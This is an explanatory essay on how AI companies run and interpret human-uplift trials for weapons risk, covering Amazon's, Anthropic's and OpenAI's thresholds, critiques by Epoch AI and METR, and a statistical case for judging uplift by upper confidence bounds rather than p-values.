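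They tested a pre-release model with people who had a little relevant training. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants had to have taken at least one college course in the relevant science without finishing a degree in it. For nuclear weapons there was no minimum. Gupta and colleagues say that including experts would have inflated the measured effect because experts already know so much. A control group should prevent that, since the experts in both groups would have the same knowledge. Their other reason is better, which is that most companies' safety policies are about whether a model creates a threat from people who could not otherwise pose one.

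The study had 527 "red teams", which Gupta and colleagues also call participants, so each team seems to have been one person. The group sizes they list add up to 531:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plan without the model | Revise the plan with the model | 178 |
| Control only | Plan without the model | – | 178 |
| Treatment only | Plan with the model | – | 175 |

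Each group was divided among the four weapon categories. To measure the gain in writing a plan from scratch, the researchers compared about 45 people who had the model with about 90 who did not in each category. To measure the gain in revising a plan, they compared the crossover group's second versions with its first.

Four to six experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage and estimated its chance of success. Experts on terrorism and policing judged practical matters, such as whether the authorities would stop the plot. Both groups also estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

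Amazon counts uplift in a category as material if at least one of these measures improves enough in both comparisons. The gain must be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures, and at least 10% of the scale (10 points on a scale from 0% to 100%).

Only the radiological category qualified. Its clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans written from scratch. The biological and nuclear categories showed no material uplift. In the chemical category, the model improved the practical side of existing plans but not their technical quality.

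Amazon also requires the plans written or revised with the model to be good in absolute terms before it makes an overall finding of uplift. One test is whether experts rate at least 10% of the model's instruction as expert level, which they did in all four categories. Another compares the experts' estimates of the plans' chance of success with the share of real plots that got as far as an attack. The average estimate was 23% for radiological plans, compared with a historical rate of 7%, and 7% for biological plans, compared with a historical rate of 26%.

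Oddly, a model that gave novices an even chance of success in a chemical plot would fall short of this second test's bar, because the historical rate for such plots is 55%. The test also compares experts' guesses about plans on paper with the outcomes of real plots, and its radiological bar of 7% rests on just three cases out of 42.

The model passed a retest after Amazon retrained it and updated its filters, but Gupta and colleagues don't give the retest's group sizes or scores. Group sizes matter because the rule requires statistical significance, which is harder to reach with fewer people, so a model could pass a small retest but fail a larger one.

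### Could Amazon's rule miss a real effect?

Amazon's rule can miss a real effect, especially when the gain is close to 10% of the scale. Suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the changes in score on revision have a standard deviation of 15, and the researchers correct for 20 measures. With groups of Amazon's size, a measure with a true gain of 10 points in both comparisons would pass only about 20% of the time, compared with about half the time for a gain of 12 points and about 85% for a gain of 15. However, a model that helps with most stages is more likely to pass on at least one measure, which is all the rule requires.

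The requirement that the gain appear in both comparisons is a more serious problem. Suppose a model improves plans written from scratch by 30 points and existing plans by 5. Amazon would not count this as material uplift, even though an attacker could get the 30-point gain by using the model from the start.

Gupta and colleagues require gains in both writing and revising to guard against statistical noise. But they conclude that the two are "fundamentally different phenomena", and in at least one category they found significant changes in opposite directions. If the two differ that much, a model's failure to help with revision is weak evidence that it doesn't help people write plans.

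Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model from the start an average 28% chance of delivering a weapon, and revised plans 17%. The other experts rated the revised plans higher on average, at 28% against 21%.

It would be safer to count a large enough gain in writing from scratch as material uplift on its own, because that comparison had a proper control group. If a gain appears only in revision, which had no such group, it should lead to another trial in which some people revise their plans without the model.

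### A large gain or a high level

Anthropic's benchmark for its Mythos Preview protocol trial depends only on how people with the model performed, not on the difference between the groups. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of the 18 possible critical failures. They averaged 4.3, so the result would have missed the benchmark no matter how badly the internet-only group had done.

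Two invented trials with the same scoring show how this rule can disagree with the 10% part of Amazon's:

| | Failures without the model | Failures with the model | Gain as share of scale | At least 10%? | Below 1.8 failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain that ends in failure | 12 | 5 | 39% | Yes | No |
| Small gain over a capable control group | 2 | 1.5 | 3% | No | Yes |

In the first trial, the model helps a great deal, but hardly anyone produces a working protocol. In the second, people with the model do well, but people without it do nearly as well.

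It may seem that the first model matters more, because it makes the larger difference. But a single critical failure ruins the procedure, so what counts is how many protocols have none. If the 18 failures are independent and equally likely, the chance of avoiding all of them is

(1 − average failures ÷ 18)¹⁸

In the first trial, the chance of a flawless protocol rises from practically zero to 0.3%. In the second, it rises from 12% to 21%. The second trial's smaller gain in average score therefore produces about 30 times as many additional flawless protocols as the first trial's larger gain. These figures are rough, because real failures probably cluster in the work of weaker participants, but they show how misleading a difference in average scores can be.

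By the same formula, about 15% of protocols would be flawless at Anthropic's benchmark of 1.8 failures, and 0.7% at the actual average of 4.3. The benchmark therefore makes sense as a test of whether people with the model are close to succeeding, but it can't show whether the model is the reason. If the control group had averaged 1.5 failures, people with a completely useless model would have met the benchmark too.

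The two results also call for different responses. The first is a warning that the next model might remove the last five failures. In the second, the developer could prevent the nine-point increase by restricting its model, but 12% of people would still succeed without it. A government would need to deal with those people in some other way.

A better rule would set a threshold for the difference in the share of people who succeed. But when success is rare, estimating that difference takes a very large trial, so developers often have to decide before they have the estimate.

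### When a developer can't rule out a danger

Anthropic was in that position when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In its planning trial, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. The company had set a ratio of five as its sign of "significant additional risk". Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. No model could have reached the threshold if scores were capped at 100%.

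Anthropic added stronger safeguards anyway. It called the step "precautionary and provisional", taken because, after further tests and improvements in the model's knowledge, it could not clearly rule out the danger. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous answers as the model writes them, monitoring for attempts to get around the filters, and rewards for people who report ways of doing so. They applied to models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use such weapons. Anthropic said they also applied to models for which crossing that threshold "has not been ruled out".

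How to read a null result depends on what a company must show before releasing a model. If it adds safeguards only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous, a trial that finds no significant uplift counts in favour of releasing the model without them. A company that must first show the danger to be small can't rely on the same result, because the trial may have been too small to detect a large effect. Under the first rule, companies therefore benefit from testing badly. Epoch AI notes that companies may have an incentive to test too little or to understate what they find.

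OpenAI recently followed similar reasoning with Astra, a model it was developing. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It tightened security and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed these measures by more than three weeks. This threshold concerns what the model can do without human guidance, so no control group was involved.

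Filters block some legitimate scientific questions, but withholding a model deprives everyone of its benefits, so it is reasonable to require stronger evidence of danger before withholding a model than before adding a filter.

Epoch AI judged Anthropic's decision largely justified, even though it found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Its review covered eight companies, four of which had published no biological evaluations. Among the other four, automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

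Epoch AI considers a low score on such questions a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous, because the questions leave out so much of the real work. The companies gave too little detail about most of their other tests for outsiders to interpret them. The written trials also did not test hands-on skill or access to a laboratory, which sceptics consider the main obstacles. Epoch AI concluded that the danger was plausible and hard to rule out.

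The Active Site trial has since tested hands-on skill, but it gave participants a laboratory, so it didn't address the second obstacle.

### Why an upper bound is more useful than a p-value

A p-value shows how surprising a result would be if the model made no difference. Someone who has to rule out a danger needs to know how large the effect could still be. An upper confidence bound gives that directly:

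upper bound = measured difference + 1.645 × standard error

If researchers ran many trials and calculated a bound this way each time, the true difference would be below the bound in about 95% of the trials. The developer then compares the bound with the largest gain it will accept.

Suppose a developer would accept a gain of up to 10 percentage points. Two invented trials give these results:

| | Small trial | Large trial |
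|---|---|---|
| People per group | 20 | 2,000 |
| Success without the model | 15% | 15% |
| Success with the model | 25% | 18% |
| Difference | 10 points | 3 points |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Upper bound | 31 points | 4.9 points |

The small trial finds no significant uplift and the large one does, so a developer who decided by p-value would approve the first model and restrict the second. But the first model could double or triple people's success rate, while the second very probably adds less than 5 percentage points. Judging each model by the upper bound on its uplift leads to the right decision in both cases.

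It also gives developers a reason to run larger trials, because adding people usually lowers the bound. If the model really makes no difference and 15% of controls succeed, a trial needs about 160 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 10 points. Ruling out a gain of 5 points takes about 630 per group, and 1 point takes nearly 16,000.

A trial can rule out a gain of a given size on one measure but not on another. In the Active Site trial, the upper limit on the gain was 6.9 points for completing the core sequence but 28.1 points for growing cells. These limits come from two-sided intervals, so they are slightly higher than the formula would give. The first limit would reassure a developer that could accept a 10-point gain, but the second would not, so the developer should choose the measure before the trial begins.

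An upper bound has two weaknesses. Someone still has to choose the acceptable gain, and nobody has a figure for it as well founded as the shoe shop's break-even point. The bound also accounts only for chance, not for a task that is easier than the real one, participants who use the model badly, or a control group that secretly uses AI.

For these reasons, a company may never be able to show that a capable model is safe without safeguards. Anthropic wrote of Mythos Preview that "it is hard to be confident" whether such a model crosses the threshold for known weapons, and it applied strong filters regardless. It also said it may examine a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. That is sensible for deciding whether to add filters, but the size of the difference still matters for deciding how good they have to be, since it determines how much someone gains by getting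 past them.

### Trials take longer than releases

Even a company that has chosen its threshold may not get a trial result in time. METR points out that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

By the time a long uplift trial produces results, the company has often replaced the model that was tested. The shoe shop doesn't have this problem, because it can test an ad in March and run the same ad in April.

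METR therefore proposes running large trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, with several models in each. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding a model is fairly cheap once researchers have recruited the participants. Companies would still run quick automated tests before each release, and would use the trials to judge how far to trust those tests. OpenAI's framework similarly separates "scalable evaluations", which every covered model undergoes, from "deep dives" such as laboratory studies.

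This would be a clear improvement, but two trials a year would provide few data points for calibrating the quick tests. The newest model will often score higher than any model in the last trial, so researchers would have to guess whether uplift keeps rising with the test score, levels off, or jumps once the model can supply the last missing step.

The proposal also assumes that companies can correct a mistake. If a trial finds uplift in a model that runs on a company's servers, the company can strengthen the safeguards, although some people may have misused the model in the meantime. METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. METR excludes models whose release can't be reversed, such as open models, because they need the evidence before release.

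METR also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters can take months to develop. Companies should decide in advance which results would require them to switch the safeguards on. Otherwise, a company that finds a 12-point gain the week before a launch will have to choose its threshold when it has the most to lose from setting a low one.
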